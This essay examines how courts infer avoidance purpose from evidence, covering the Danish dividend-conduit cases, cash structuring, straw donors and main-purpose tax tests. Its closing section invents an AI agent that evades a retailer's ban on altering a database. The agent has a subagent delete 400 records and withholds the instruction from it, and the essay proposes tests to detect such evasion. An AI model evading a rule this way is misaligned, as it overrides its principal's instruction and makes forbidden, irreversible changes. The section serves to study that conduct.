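This is close to the test in many tax treaties, which reserve their lower rates on dividends for the "beneficial owner", the person who is really free to use and enjoy the payment. The OECD, which drafts a model treaty, says in its guidance that a company does not normally qualify if its powers over the income are so narrow that it merely administers the money for others.

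**A structure set up as the law changed.** In 2004 Congress gave American companies a temporary chance to bring foreign profits home on favourable terms. NetApp decided to bring home as much as it could from Bermuda and settled on $550 million. The Court of Justice held that setting up a structure close to a change in tax law can strengthen the other indications. I think the timing explains NetApp's hurry better than its use of a Cyprus company. NetApp could have used the American tax break without one, but once it wanted cash out of Denmark quickly, it had an immediate reason to avoid the Danish tax.

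These indications overlap, as the badges of fraud do. A company that has to pass on everything it receives will usually do so quickly and make little profit, so three of the indications may come from one fact. The Court of Justice requires the indications to be consistent, but consistent indications can still come from the same fact. The dates on which the group formed the Cyprus company and sold it the shares are separate evidence, because a duty to pass the money on would not explain them.

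The burden of proof also differs from the American cases, where the taxpayer had to show that the middle company was genuine. In Europe the company must show that it meets the formal conditions for the exemption, but the tax authority must prove the abuse. It is enough for the authority to prove that the company claiming the exemption was a conduit. The authority does not have to identify the beneficial owner, which the court thought could be impossible when the money had gone through companies outside the EU.

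### What the Danish Supreme Court did with three dividends

The cases then went back to Denmark. By its own summary, the Danish Supreme Court (2023) considered them under Danish law, the EU directive and Denmark's treaties with Cyprus, Luxembourg and the United States. According to the Danish law firm Plesner's *The Danish Supreme Court has given its judgment in the first two* (2023), the court ruled on 9 January 2023 that NetApp should have withheld tax on its 2005 dividend but not on its 2006 dividend, and that TDC would have to withhold tax on a planned dividend. Deloitte's *The Danish "beneficial owner" cases* notes that the NetApp ruling largely went against the High Court's.

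The 2005 dividend was the €76 million that stayed in Cyprus for a day. The Danish company approved the 2006 dividend, about €12.3 million, in October 2006 but did not pay it to the Cyprus company until 2010. NetApp claimed that the $550 million the Bermuda company had sent to the American parent in April 2006 already included this amount as a dividend still to come. The tax ministry disputed this because there were no supporting documents.

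NetApp's claim mattered because Denmark did not tax dividends paid to a foreign parent company if a treaty with the parent's country reduced the tax, as the American treaty did. If the money was really going to the United States, sending it through the Cyprus company had saved no Danish tax, so there was much less reason to think that anyone had used Cyprus to avoid the tax. That would explain why the 2006 dividend was not taxed.

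NetApp could make a similar argument about the 2005 dividend, since the American parent received $550 million about five months after the Cyprus company had passed on the €76 million. But the Bermuda company financed the $550 million from its own funds and a bank loan, so it is hard to tell whether the Danish money was included. The Court of Justice had also warned that a treaty with the final recipient's country does not rule out abuse. A company that wants the benefit of such a treaty can pay the dividend there directly.

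Plesner's *NetApp* describes the 2006 dividend as the only one in these cases on which the Supreme Court found for the taxpayer. Both NetApp dividends involved the same Cyprus company, so its lack of substance can't explain the different results. A court has to look at each payment, even when it knows the recipient is little more than a shell.

In TDC's case, there was no payment to trace. Private equity funds had bought TDC through a chain that included a Luxembourg holding company, which by 2011 owned more than half of TDC's shares. TDC asked the tax authority in advance whether it could pay the holding company about €805 million free of tax. It argued that nobody could know for certain how the holding company would use the money, because that company had its own management. The ministry replied that it could not answer without knowing how the money would be used.

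TDC then said the authority could assume that the money would go to the Luxembourg company's parent, and that part of it would then go to companies controlled by the funds or to creditors. TDC expected the funds' investors, many of them in the United States, to receive money eventually, but did not know how. The Luxembourg tax authority had certified that the holding company was the beneficial owner, but according to the Danish government, the certificate did not give the facts behind that conclusion. TDC's account was therefore important evidence of where the money would go, although it did not admit that the group had chosen Luxembourg to avoid Danish tax.

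Plesner's *Danish Supreme Court rules against tax payers in two "beneficial owner" cases* (2023) reports that in May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Takeda and against NTC, a holding company in TDC's group, in cases about interest payments. Takeda's case illustrates that the authority need not identify the real owner. The High Court had accepted that a Luxembourg company was the beneficial owner of the interest. The Supreme Court accepted neither that company nor its shareholders as the beneficial owner, and Takeda still had to pay the tax.

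### Holding companies do this anyway

One objection is that a sign of a conduit proves very little if honest holding companies show it almost as often as abusive ones do. Holding companies exist to own shares in other companies, so they need few staff and normally pass dividends up to their owners. An American investor might own five European businesses through one Luxembourg company because this makes them easier to finance or sell together. That company could show most of the signs of a conduit even if nobody had thought about withholding tax.

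The Court of Justice's partial answer was that passing a dividend on indicates abuse only if the recipient could not have claimed the exemption, so an ordinary dividend that moves up a chain of qualifying EU companies does not indicate abuse. Seeking the best tax treatment does not create a presumption of abuse either. Where a direct payment would have been tax-free anyway, the court accepted that a group may have an innocent aim and "cannot be reproached" for choosing a less direct structure.

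This protects groups that saved no tax. It gives less protection to the American investor with five businesses, who did save tax but also had a good reason for the Luxembourg company. Tax Journal's *CJEU ruling on the Parent-Subsidiary Directive and abuse of law* says the judgment only "pays lip service" to earlier rulings, such as *Cadbury Schweppes*, that were more tolerant of tax-motivated choices. I think the criticism is fair if the main evidence is that the company passed its dividends on. Such a group can still bring evidence of its business reason, but that may not protect it if having tax as one of its principal objectives is enough for a finding of abuse.

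The objection is much weaker against NetApp's 2005 dividend. The Bermuda company sold the Danish company to its new Cyprus subsidiary less than two weeks before the Danish company approved the dividend. As in Aiken, we can compare the position before and after the change. The group already owned the Danish company, so the need to own it does not explain the change. TDC's Luxembourg parent, however, had acquired its large holding in 2010, a year before the planned dividend, and it held the shares in a business that the funds had really bought. The timing is therefore weaker evidence of purpose in TDC's case, and the case against it depends more on where the money was going.

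## Structured deposits and straw donors: proof from a pattern of payments

The groups in the dividend cases moved large sums openly, and the dispute was about whose money it was. People also get around rules by splitting one payment into many or sending it through many people. Each payment looks ordinary, so any evidence of purpose has to come from the pattern they form.

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the tax authority. Structuring means arranging cash transactions so that the bank never files that report. For example, a customer with $27,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 at each of three banks, and none of them would have to report it. Congress made structuring a specific crime in 1986, but only when it is done "for the purpose of evading" the reports, so a person who makes the same three deposits for some other reason commits no offence.

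### Thirty-two deposits

William MacPherson, a New York City police officer who also rented out property, deposited $258,100 in cash into accounts at three Staten Island banks in less than four months. *United States of America v. William Macpherson* (Raggi, 2005), the federal appeals court's opinion, lists every deposit.

| Date | Cash deposits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 26, 27 and 28 September 2000 | $9,000, $8,000 and $3,000, one a day | $20,000 |
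| 2, 11 and 18 October; 1, 7 and 13 November | $9,000 at each of three banks, on each of the six days | $162,000 |
| 28 December | $4,000, $5,500 and $8,000, at three banks | $17,500 |
| 5 January 2001 | $4,400, $9,200 and $9,200, at three banks | $22,800 |
| 8 and 10 January | $9,100 and $9,000, one a day | $18,100 |
| 16 January | $2,000, $8,700 and $7,000, at three banks | $17,700 |

Twenty-three of the 32 deposits were between $9,000 and $9,200, and none was larger. The prosecution's theory was that MacPherson had been hiding the money from someone who was injured at one of his properties and sued him for $2.5 million in December 1997. It did not claim that the money came from crime. MacPherson had no insurance, and while the suit was pending he sold five properties and withdrew $220,000 in cash. He settled for $27,000 in September 2000 and started making the deposits that month.

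The prosecution had to prove that MacPherson knew banks must report large cash transactions and that he meant to prevent the reports. It had no direct evidence of either. The jury convicted him, but the trial judge, Sterling Johnson, overturned the verdict with very little explanation. He accepted the defence's argument that the evidence of knowledge was insufficient, although earlier in the trial he had ruled that a bank manager's testimony could support a finding that MacPherson knew.

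The appeals court reinstated the verdict. Raggi reasoned that MacPherson already had the cash, so he wasn't depositing income as it came in. He could have deposited it all at once, but he made 32 deposits, and on six days he went to three different banks and deposited exactly $9,000 at each. Avoiding the reports would explain both the extra trips and the amounts. The pattern is evidence of knowledge as well as intent, because someone who didn't know about the $10,000 threshold would have no reason to keep his deposits just below it.

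Raggi relied on an older case, *Nersesian*, in which the pattern was weaker. A group had spent $117,000 in cash on more than a hundred money orders of $1,000 each, at banks all over New York. Each money order was far below $10,000. The court admitted that the defendant might not have known about the reports, but held that a jury could infer that he did.

MacPherson's four cash withdrawals were further evidence of what he knew. Each exceeded $10,000, so Citibank had reported them all. The manager who handled the first, for $80,000, did not remember him, but she testified that she always filled in the government form with the customer across the desk. Nineteen months later he withdrew $140,000 from three branches in one day, and each branch checked his identity to complete a form. Raggi thought it very unlikely that a police officer would go through this repeatedly without learning what the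 forms were for. She distinguished *Baydoun*, where a teller told a man with $16,700 only that she would have to fill out a "form". He deposited $3,000 and brought in the rest over the next two days. Another appeals court found no evidence that he meant to keep anything from the government, since he might have thought the form was the bank's own.

MacPherson's withdrawals also give him some support. He had let a bank report him four times even though he was hiding money from a plaintiff. The lawsuit was over by the time of the deposits, and he argued that he no longer had a motive. Raggi declined to guess at one. A jury may weigh the absence of a motive, but the prosecution does not have to prove one. She cited a case in which a man claimed he had structured transactions to hide money from his ex-wife, not from the government. That court rejected the argument as immaterial, and Raggi pointed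 out that the statute does not mention a person's reason for wanting to avoid a report.

An appeals court in this position asks only whether any reasonable jury could have convicted, so the ruling does not mean that 32 such deposits prove guilt. Raggi left the choice between an innocent and a guilty reading to the jury, and another jury could have acquitted MacPherson on the same evidence. The same court has also rejected structuring convictions. Justia's *United States v. Taylor* (2016) summarizes the case of a defendant convicted of a cocaine conspiracy and seven counts of structuring. The court upheld the drug conviction and reversed the other seven, although a cocaine dealer has a much stronger motive than MacPherson had to keep his cash out of official reports.

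### Ratzlaf and the change in the law

Waldemar Ratzlaf's purpose was much easier to prove. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's case brief, *Ratzlaf v. United States*, he owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. An employee told him that the casino would have to report the payment and that banks had the same duty. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

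The question in his appeal was whether he also had to know that structuring was illegal. The law at the time punished only people who violated it "willfully". In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this meant knowing that structuring was illegal. Ginsburg (1994) wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious", so a person could do it without realising that it was wrong.

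This made the prosecution's task much harder, because Ratzlaf would have bought the same checks whether he thought he was committing a crime or thought he had found a lawful way round the rule. Within the year Congress removed the willfulness requirement. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and intended to evade it, but a sincere belief that splitting the money was legal is no longer a defence.

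Prosecutors could still prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. In *Simon*, a case about deposits made before the change, the defendant was a stockbroker whose own business had to report cash. The appeals court held that a jury could infer this knowledge from his "extensive efforts". That inference is weaker than the one in *MacPherson*. Effort is good evidence that someone badly wanted to avoid a report, but a person who thought avoiding it was legal might take just as much trouble.

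### Pras Michel's donors

American law limits how much one person may give to a candidate and bars foreigners from giving at all. Neither rule would work if donors could use other people's names, so 52 U.S.C. § 30122 prohibits contributions "in the name of another person". A straw donor is someone who lends his name for such a contribution.

Prakazrel "Pras" Michel, a founding member of the Fugees, used straw donors in 2012 to pass on money from Jho Low, a Malaysian financier. Justice Department prosecutors alleged that Low sent Michel about $21.6 million between June and November of that year, and that Michel paid about $865,000 of it to some 20 people to give to a committee supporting Barack Obama's re-election.

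The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviews the trial evidence in *United States of America v. Prakazrel Michel* (2024). Seven recipients testified, and the sums they described for themselves and their spouses total about $337,000. Most had received $30,000 to $40,000 each. Two recalled Michel telling them he had reached his own limit. The committee then reported the straw donors to the Federal Election Commission as the real contributors. An FBI agent traced $600,000 from an account that Low controlled through an associate, Eric Tan, to Michel and then to the donors.

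Michel also gave to Black Men Vote, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums if it spends them independently of the candidate). The Star's *US charges Jho Low, ex-Fugees rapper, over funding in 2012 election* (2019) found that the indictment's dates and amounts for these gifts matched the super PAC's public disclosures. The match confirms that the gifts took place, but the disclosures listed Michel and his company as the source, and only the bank records traced the money to Low.

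The prosecution hardly needed the pattern of payments to prove that Michel meant to evade the contribution limit. He agreed under cross-examination that he had given people money to contribute in their names because he could give no more himself. Direct evidence of intent to evade is rarely this clear. But he maintained that the money was his own once Low had sent it, and that he was using it to get Low a photograph with Obama.

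After the verdict, his lawyers argued that there was no evidence that the two men had agreed to break the law. The trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, held that the jury could infer an agreement from the circumstances. In May 2012 a club promoter, Joel Rousseau, had emailed Low that "being a foreigner is not a problem" if he owned a US corporation. She took this as evidence that both men knew about the ban on foreign money. The email is also consistent with a belief that this was a lawful exception. Tan also emailed Rousseau asking him to keep a Malaysian citizen's name out of their emails, which is harder to explain innocently.

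MacPherson's banks did not know why he was depositing $9,000 at a time. Straw donors usually know why someone has given them money, so each one Michel recruited was another potential witness.

The jury convicted Michel on all ten counts in April 2023, including witness tampering and illegal lobbying, and Kollar-Kotelly sentenced him to 14 years in November 2025. One of his complaints about the trial, according to Music Times' *Fugees' Pras Michel Faces Prison After Court Rejects Bail Pending Appeal* (2026), is that the court let an FBI agent give opinions on his guilt. An agent can trace where money went, but the jury must decide why Michel sent it. The appeals court refused to release him while it considers the case. He reported to prison on 30 April 2026, and HotNewHipHop's *Pras Begins His 14-Year Prison Sentence Over Illegal Campaign Scheme* quotes his spokesperson as saying the appeal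 is in its "very beginning stages".

### Companies formed just before they donate

Michel gave Black Men Vote about $1.2 million in September and October 2012, $350,000 of it in his own name and $875,000 through SPM Holdings, a company he had set up that July. In April 2015 a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleged that he had used SPM to hide his identity. He replied that he had used the company only because of "cash flow".

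Such cases are difficult because an American company may lawfully give its own money to a super PAC. A company that donates soon after it is formed may be a new business or just another name for its owner. In 2016 three of the six commissioners, Matthew Petersen, Caroline Hunter and Lee Goodman, proposed to test whether someone had deliberately funnelled money through the company to evade the disclosure rules. Signs of this would include the company having no income or real investment of its own, or existing only to make contributions. But they declined to apply the test to the complaints then before them, including the one about SPM, because donors had not had fair warning of it.

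The other three commissioners wanted to pursue the cases, and the tie ended them. The statute bans giving in another's name and does not mention purpose, which is a strong argument against the test. Voters who see only a company's name are just as uninformed if its owner found the company's account convenient as if the owner wanted to hide. The argument for the test is that, without it, an owner could break the law just by paying from an ordinary family business.

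Neither side knew that the money had come from Low. The complaint treated Michel as the hidden donor, but he was an intermediary. The commissioners' signs might not have exposed this, because SPM claimed income and investments, and a company with real assets can still pass on someone else's money.

### When a pattern is innocent

Suppose a grocer's insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises. He goes to the bank whenever his takings approach that amount, and after a few months his deposits resemble MacPherson's. The insurance limit explains why he keeps each deposit under $10,000, so another twenty deposits of $9,000 would not weaken his explanation.

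Sales records could help check his story. If it is true, the cash came in gradually and his deposits would vary with his takings. He would also have no need for three banks. The same explanation would not account for MacPherson's deposits, because he had held the money for years and carried $27,000 around Staten Island on each of six days.

Repeated amounts are weaker evidence when the payments are campaign donations. Twenty managers at one company may all give the same amount on the same day because they went to the same fundraiser and each gave the legal maximum. The pattern becomes suspicious if their employer paid each of them the same sum the week before, though that could still be an annual bonus. To rule that out, an investigator would need to know whether managers who gave nothing also got the money, and whether those who took it were free to keep it. One of Michel's seven witnesses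 received $32,000 to contribute but gave it back.

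## Whose purpose, and must anyone have it? JTI Acquisition and PepsiCo

MacPherson and Michel were individuals, so the courts knew whose intentions to look for. A company can only have a purpose through the people who act for it, and in a corporate group those people may work for different companies. For example, a tax manager might design a structure, a chief executive approve it, and the directors of a subsidiary sign the papers. British courts try to find out what the relevant people had in mind. Australian courts ask what purpose an observer would infer from the arrangement, so what anyone was thinking matters much less.

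### A British buyer for a Texas company

On 13 May 2011 Joy Global, an American maker of mining machinery, agreed to buy LeTourneau, a Texas manufacturer, for $1.1 billion. The First-tier Tribunal's *JTI Acquisition Company (2011) Limited v HMRC* (2022) describes what the group did next. On 2 June the accounting firm Deloitte presented what Joy Global's head of tax, Patrick O'Brien, called a "global tax planning idea", and the group carried it out within weeks:

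- Joy Global borrowed about $500 million from an American bank and passed $1.1 billion to a subsidiary, Joy Technologies.
- Joy Technologies formed a British company, JTI Acquisition, on 8 June. It paid $50 million for shares in the new company and lent it $500 million free of interest and $550 million at interest.
- On 22 June Joy Global assigned the purchase contract to JTI Acquisition, which completed the purchase the same day.
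- In August Joy Technologies transferred the $550 million loan to a new company in the Cayman Islands.

JTI Acquisition could deduct the interest on its loan for British tax and pass the deductions to profitable British companies in the group. The Cayman Islands did not tax the interest, and neither did the United States, which treated both new companies as branches of their American parent. Using a Cayman lender also kept the loan outside British rules against this sort of mismatch. JTI Acquisition claimed £40,050,776 of interest deductions over four years, worth about £9 million in tax. HMRC refused them under the main-purpose rule, which was also decisive in BlackRock.

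As in Aiken, the dates help show purpose. Joy Global had committed to buying LeTourneau nearly three weeks before Deloitte's presentation, and it could have completed the purchase itself. Its reasons for wanting LeTourneau therefore do not explain why a British company made the purchase.

### What the documents and the witness proved

JTI Acquisition gave the tax authority, HMRC, some 17,000 documents, unindexed and unsorted. HMRC reduced them to 384 pages for the hearing.

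The planning papers showed how much tax the group expected to save and who knew about it. O'Brien told Michael Olsen, the group's chief financial officer, that the first full year's saving in Britain would be about 13 times Deloitte's fee. On 7 June O'Brien sent Olsen and two British executives, Wayne Kisten and Mike Mannion, a "Tax Planning Matrix" that put the British saving at $6.3 million a year. The three recipients became JTI Acquisition's directors the next day. Merrill Lynch had prepared a detailed business case for buying LeTourneau, but when HMRC asked why the group had chosen Britain, the company's solicitors pointed to no document from the time that explained the choice.

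The emails show how people inside the group understood the plan. Vicki Willis, an accountant in the British business, wrote that it "appears to be being done solely for tax planning". Olsen dismissed this as Willis's own view. It was, but Kisten had asked her for it, so her email is also evidence of what one director had read. Robbin Krueger, in the American legal department, did not want to send the directors a formal information pack. Krueger described them as "employees of ours" who were "well informed on our intentions", and called Olsen "a contributing architect of this plan".

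Other documents were meant for the record. On 10 June the company secretary sent the directors a pack that included O'Brien's matrix, and Paul Wagner, a tax manager, asked her to resend it without the matrix. The directors had received the matrix three days earlier, so removing it could change only what the file showed. Five days before the board met, the group's lawyers had draft minutes that already referred to a letter Joy Global's president, Ted Doheny, was due to sign the next day. In it he told the directors to consider the purchase "on its own merits only" and to ignore any broader benefit to the group.

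Judge Heidi Poon, who heard the case, thought the meeting gave a "veneer of formality" to a decision the group had already made. Her reading of the letter is open to question. Lawyers often draft minutes in advance, and a parent company may properly remind directors to look after their own company. Poon also found that Deloitte had directed the letter, but the advice she cited was about putting business papers in the pack. Even if the letter was innocent, it helps the company's case no more than the similar advice in the board minutes helped BlackRock's.

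Olsen was the only witness. Three other people had signed affidavits, but the company did not call them for cross-examination, so Poon disregarded the affidavits. She rejected each of Olsen's business reasons for using a British company.

| Olsen's reason | Poon's answer |
|---|---|
| The group wanted to move some borrowing out of the United States | The bank loan stayed there, and the British loan duplicated it inside the group |
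| The British business had the "critical mass" to repay debt | JTI Acquisition had no trade and paid interest partly by issuing more loan notes |
| Profits held abroad could escape US tax until the group brought them home | The United States treated the company as a branch, so there was nothing to defer |
| It was easy to form a company in Britain | That did not explain why an American business needed a British owner |

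Olsen was the witness most useful to HMRC. Under cross-examination he agreed that the other two directors relied on him and that he had read and understood the matrix, so it made no difference whether the pack included it. The emails proved what the tax department wanted, and his answers helped connect that aim to the board.

His best point was that tax did not drive the group's strategy, although the group tried to carry out every transaction as tax-efficiently as it could, and many honest companies could say the same. The company's lawyers added that nobody would spend more than $1 billion on a business to save £9 million in tax. Poon replied that the group was going to buy LeTourneau anyway, so it was choosing between saving about $6.3 million a year and saving nothing.

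People in the group were just as open afterwards. In July 2011 O'Brien told an insurer that the structure was "set up from a tax planning perspective". In March 2012 Kisten wrote that the directors needed to hold board meetings for good governance and to "preserve the tax benefits". Later remarks are weaker evidence of what the directors intended in June 2011, but O'Brien had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of tax to an insurer.

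### How the group's aim became the company's

Poon found that the real decision-makers were at Joy Global and that there had been no "genuine" decision in Britain. In *JTI Acquisitions Company (2011) Limited v HMRC* (2023), the Upper Tribunal upheld her decision. JTI Acquisition then argued that both tribunals had wrongly asked why the group chose it to make the purchase, when the statute is about the company's own purposes in borrowing. It said it had borrowed because it needed the money to buy LeTourneau.

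In *JTI Acquisition Company (2011) Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal accepted part of this argument. Lord Justice Newey agreed that a group's purposes do not automatically become those of a company it creates. The court must look at the intentions of the people who decide for that company, normally its directors, and the group's plan matters only if it informs those intentions. Elliott and Glover (2024), in *Unallowable purpose and corporate groups*, read the decision as confirming the approach in BlackRock.

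The company still lost. All three directors knew that the group had adopted the plan for tax reasons, and they set out to perform the company's part in it. Newey therefore concluded that the company's purpose was to help obtain the tax advantage, even though he accepted that the board could formally have refused and saw no reason to doubt that the directors had considered the company's interests.

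JTI Acquisition's directors approved the loan in order to carry out the plan, and the company had no other business that could have given them a separate reason. The inference of purpose therefore rests on more than knowledge. A bank that lent to Joy Global on its usual terms might have known about the plan without sharing its aim, much as FedEx knew about the pharmacies.

Newey went further than he needed to. He said that if a company will go along with a scheme whatever its purpose, it may have a tax avoidance purpose even if it does not realise that the scheme is about tax. The intention of the scheme's promoters may be enough. Otherwise a group could defeat the rule by appointing directors who ask no questions. But it is odd to call a purpose subjective when nobody who decided for the company had it. Tax Journal's *No joy for JTIAC* criticises the court for extending the rule when many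 practitioners had hoped for limits. That criticism is stronger against this passage than against the result, because the directors in this case knew the scheme was about tax.

The outcome also looks strange beside BlackRock. BlackRock's British-resident company never controlled the business it helped to buy, yet the court found that it had a commercial purpose as well as a tax one. JTI Acquisition bought the whole of LeTourneau, but Poon found that it had no commercial purpose. Her finding rested largely on her view of Olsen's evidence, and Newey acknowledged that a different tribunal might have disagreed with her. Even so, he thought a finding of commercial purpose would not have saved the company any tax, because without the scheme there would have been no loan, and the interest would still have been wholly attributable to the tax purpose.

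### Two American companies describe their own deals

The American insurer AIG claimed about $48 million in 1997 tax credits for foreign taxes on a set of cross-border financing deals. Its internal papers described the deals as tax-driven, but AIG argued that it had also expected to profit from them before tax. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York refused to let AIG win without a trial, and the company settled in 2020, so there was never a trial on how much the descriptions proved. They are good evidence that tax mattered to the people who wrote them, but they don't rule out an expectation of profit, which American courts also consider.

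Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, went much further and formally admitted that it had no substantial purpose other than tax. The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) concerns a plan called Project Soy, which the company carried out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created billions of dollars of paper earnings in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, a Liberty Global affiliate sold its interest in the subsidiary to the group's British parent. Those earnings let the company treat its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deduct all of it. It sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

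American courts can disregard such a plan under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress codified in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, courts respect a transaction only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer also has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. Liberty Global admitted during the lawsuit that the first three steps failed both conditions. Its case depended on the argument that the doctrine was not relevant to Project Soy.

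The government did not need the admission about purpose. A transaction must meet both conditions, so the admission that the steps had changed nothing economically would have been enough. The trial court relied on both admissions and noted that the undisputed evidence supported them. On appeal, the Tenth Circuit had to decide only whether the doctrine was relevant. It held, by two votes to one, that it was, because the company had used the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. That holding depended on Congress's intent, so the decision is little help in inferring a company's purpose when the company disputes it.

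### Purpose as an observer would see it

Australia's general anti-avoidance rule, known as Part IVA, does not require a court to find out what anyone had in mind. The court considers eight matters and decides whether they point to a dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit:

- how the people involved entered into the scheme and carried it out
- its form and its substance
- its timing and how long it lasted
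- the tax result it would produce if Part IVA did not apply
- any change in the taxpayer's finances
- any change in the finances of people connected with the taxpayer
- any other consequence for any of them
- the nature of the connection between them.

The purpose can belong to anyone who entered into or carried out any part of the scheme. On facts like those in JTI Acquisition, an Australian court could therefore rely on the parent company's purpose without finding that the subsidiary's directors shared it.

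The High Court of Australia explained the method in *Commissioner of Taxation v Hart* (2004). Mr and Mrs Hart borrowed A$298,000, partly to buy a new home and partly to refinance their old one, which they planned to rent out. About A$95,000 of the loan was for the rental property, and only the interest on that part was deductible. Under their lender's "wealth optimiser" product, all their repayments went towards the home part of the loan, and the unpaid interest on the rental part was added to the rental debt. At an illustrative 7 percent a year, the rental debt would grow to about A$133,000 in five years. Interest for the sixth year would be about A$9,300, compared with A$6,700 if they had paid the interest as it fell due.

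The Harts had an obvious private reason to borrow: they wanted to buy one house and keep another. A lower court had accepted this reason, much as JTI Acquisition later hoped a British court would accept that it borrowed to buy LeTourneau. The High Court unanimously ruled against the Harts. Their need for two loans did not explain why they paid off only one. The court compared the product with an ordinary loan, and the unusual terms made sense only because of the tax deduction. It did not have to decide whether the Harts had understood the scheme or cared about the tax.

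This comparison is much harder when there is no standard product. In *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo* (August 2025), an unrelated company, Schweppes Australia, bottled and sold Pepsi and Gatorade. It bought the concentrate from an Australian company in the PepsiCo group and got the right to use the brands without paying a separate royalty. The tax office argued that part of the price was really for the brands, so Australia could tax that part as a royalty. Alternatively, it relied on the diverted profits tax, a 40 percent tax within Part IVA that requires only that a tax benefit was one of the principal purposes.

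Proving a tax benefit requires comparing what happened with what might reasonably have happened instead. The tax office proposed a contract that openly charged for the brands as well as the concentrate. Four of the seven judges (Gordon, Edelman, Steward and Gleeson) did not think this was a reasonable alternative. Two independent businesses had agreed a price for concentrate, and Schweppes gave other things in return for PepsiCo's brands, such as a commitment to bottle and sell the drinks. On this view there was no tax benefit, so there was no purpose of obtaining one. Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones disagreed. They thought part of the price was for the valuable brands, and they would have applied the diverted profits tax.

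The lower courts had divided too, with the trial judge siding with the tax office and an appeals court reversing him by two votes to one. These disagreements were about what the bargain was and what a normal one would have looked like, not about whether a PepsiCo executive had told the truth. More evidence of anyone's state of mind would not have settled those questions.

Many tax treaties now contain a similar test. An authority can refuse a treaty benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it would fit the aims of the treaty. Under the OECD's guidance, the authority does not need conclusive proof of intent, but the tax effect alone will not usually be enough. Canada's general anti-avoidance rule also depends on what one may reasonably consider the purpose to be, and the 2024 reform lowered the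 rule's threshold but kept this approach.

### Hidden aims and ordinary planning

The two approaches would often give the same answer. Most of the evidence against JTI Acquisition would also count in Australia, including the late arrival of Deloitte's plan, the empty company and the loan that duplicated another. British judges do not simply accept what directors say about their own purposes either. The approaches differ most when the features of an arrangement suggest one purpose and the private evidence suggests another.

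Suppose a group has run a busy finance office in Luxembourg for years, and its treasurer admits in an email that a new loan went through that office only to save tax. An observer might see an ordinary loan, but a court looking for the real aim could use the email to reach the right answer. Now suppose a family business adopts an odd structure because its owner sincerely but wrongly believes it will protect the firm from lawsuits, and it also happens to save a great deal of tax. The owner's honest testimony could save him in Britain, but in Australia it would carry little weight if the structure's features pointed to tax.

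A subjective test also benefits groups that are careful about what they write. HMRC had O'Brien's figures because he emailed them. If he had explained them only by telephone, and Willis had not put her doubts in writing, the file would have contained a business case for LeTourneau, Doheny's letter and a set of orderly minutes. Wagner's request helped HMRC because the group kept the email in which he made it, and a group with better advice may leave no such record.

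The features of an arrangement are harder to stage than evidence of purpose, but a group can still do it. It can hire two employees, wait a year before passing the money on, or leave a small profit in the middle company, as the utility did in the Northern Indiana case. These measures cost more than a letter to the board, and some of them change the substance of the arrangement. An objective test can also apply where there may be no mind to examine, which is one reason lawyers have proposed such standards for AI systems.

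The main danger of an objective test is that tax often explains ordinary choices. A company that needs money can issue shares or borrow, and it may borrow because interest is deductible. In a 1960s case that the Court of Appeal quotes, Lord Upjohn warned against inferring an avoidance purpose merely because a business had chosen the cheaper of two ways to carry out a genuine transaction. Judge Allison Eid argued in her Liberty Global dissent that Congress often lets taxpayers choose a form for tax reasons alone, and sometimes wants them to. A court that demands another reason may therefore take away a benefit that Congress meant to give.

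The threshold largely determines how serious this danger is. Under Australia's general rule, tax must be the dominant purpose, so a company can borrow mainly to build a factory and partly for the deduction without being caught. A "one of the main purposes" test could catch the same company unless the law adds a further protection, such as Canada's requirement of misuse or abuse.

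## An AI agent that hands work to a subagent: what evasion would consist in

Courts have applied these tests to people and companies. An invented case helps identify evidence that could explain why an AI agent used a subagent.

A software firm runs an AI agent for a retailer. The retailer asks for a sales report and tells the agent not to alter the customer database. The report fails because the database contains 400 duplicate records. The agent could write the report around the duplicates, but that would be slower than deleting them, which the retailer has forbidden. The agent starts a subagent and tells it to "sort out the duplicates so the report runs". It doesn't pass on the instruction not to alter the database, and the subagent deletes the records.

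At least three explanations fit these facts:

- **Saving effort.** The subagent has a database tool that the agent lacks, and the agent hands over fiddly jobs whenever a helper can do them faster. It left the instruction out because it keeps its messages short.
- **Misreading.** The agent took the instruction to cover only its own actions, perhaps assuming that the retailer wanted specialised agents to handle the database.
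- **Getting round the rule.** The agent understood that the retailer wanted the records left alone, and used the subagent because it could not delete them itself without disobeying.

Misreading the rule is easy to confuse with evading it, because in both cases the rule is the agent's reason for using the subagent. The difference is whether the agent understood what the retailer wanted. If it did, and relied on a gap in the wording, it was evading the rule.

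### What each explanation predicts

An investigator can rerun the agent's decision many times with one thing changed, as researchers have done with several real models. The investigator can remove the instruction, extend it to "neither you nor any agent you start may alter the database", or leave it alone and give the agent the subagent's tool, so that the agent could delete the records directly as easily as it could delegate.

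The rates below are invented. Each is the share of runs in which the agent hands the duplicates to a subagent. We assume that it does so 20 percent of the time for no particular reason.

| Condition | Saving effort | Misreading | Getting round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Instruction removed | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Instruction covers helpers | 80%, but the agent passes the instruction on | 20% | anywhere from 20% to 80% |
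| Direct route equally cheap | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Removing the instruction makes no difference to an agent that delegates to save effort. An agent that delegated because of the instruction can now delete the records itself. Giving the agent the tool has the opposite effect, since it removes the saving but leaves the instruction in place. (If the agent then uses the tool to delete the records, it has disobeyed openly, which isn't evasion.)

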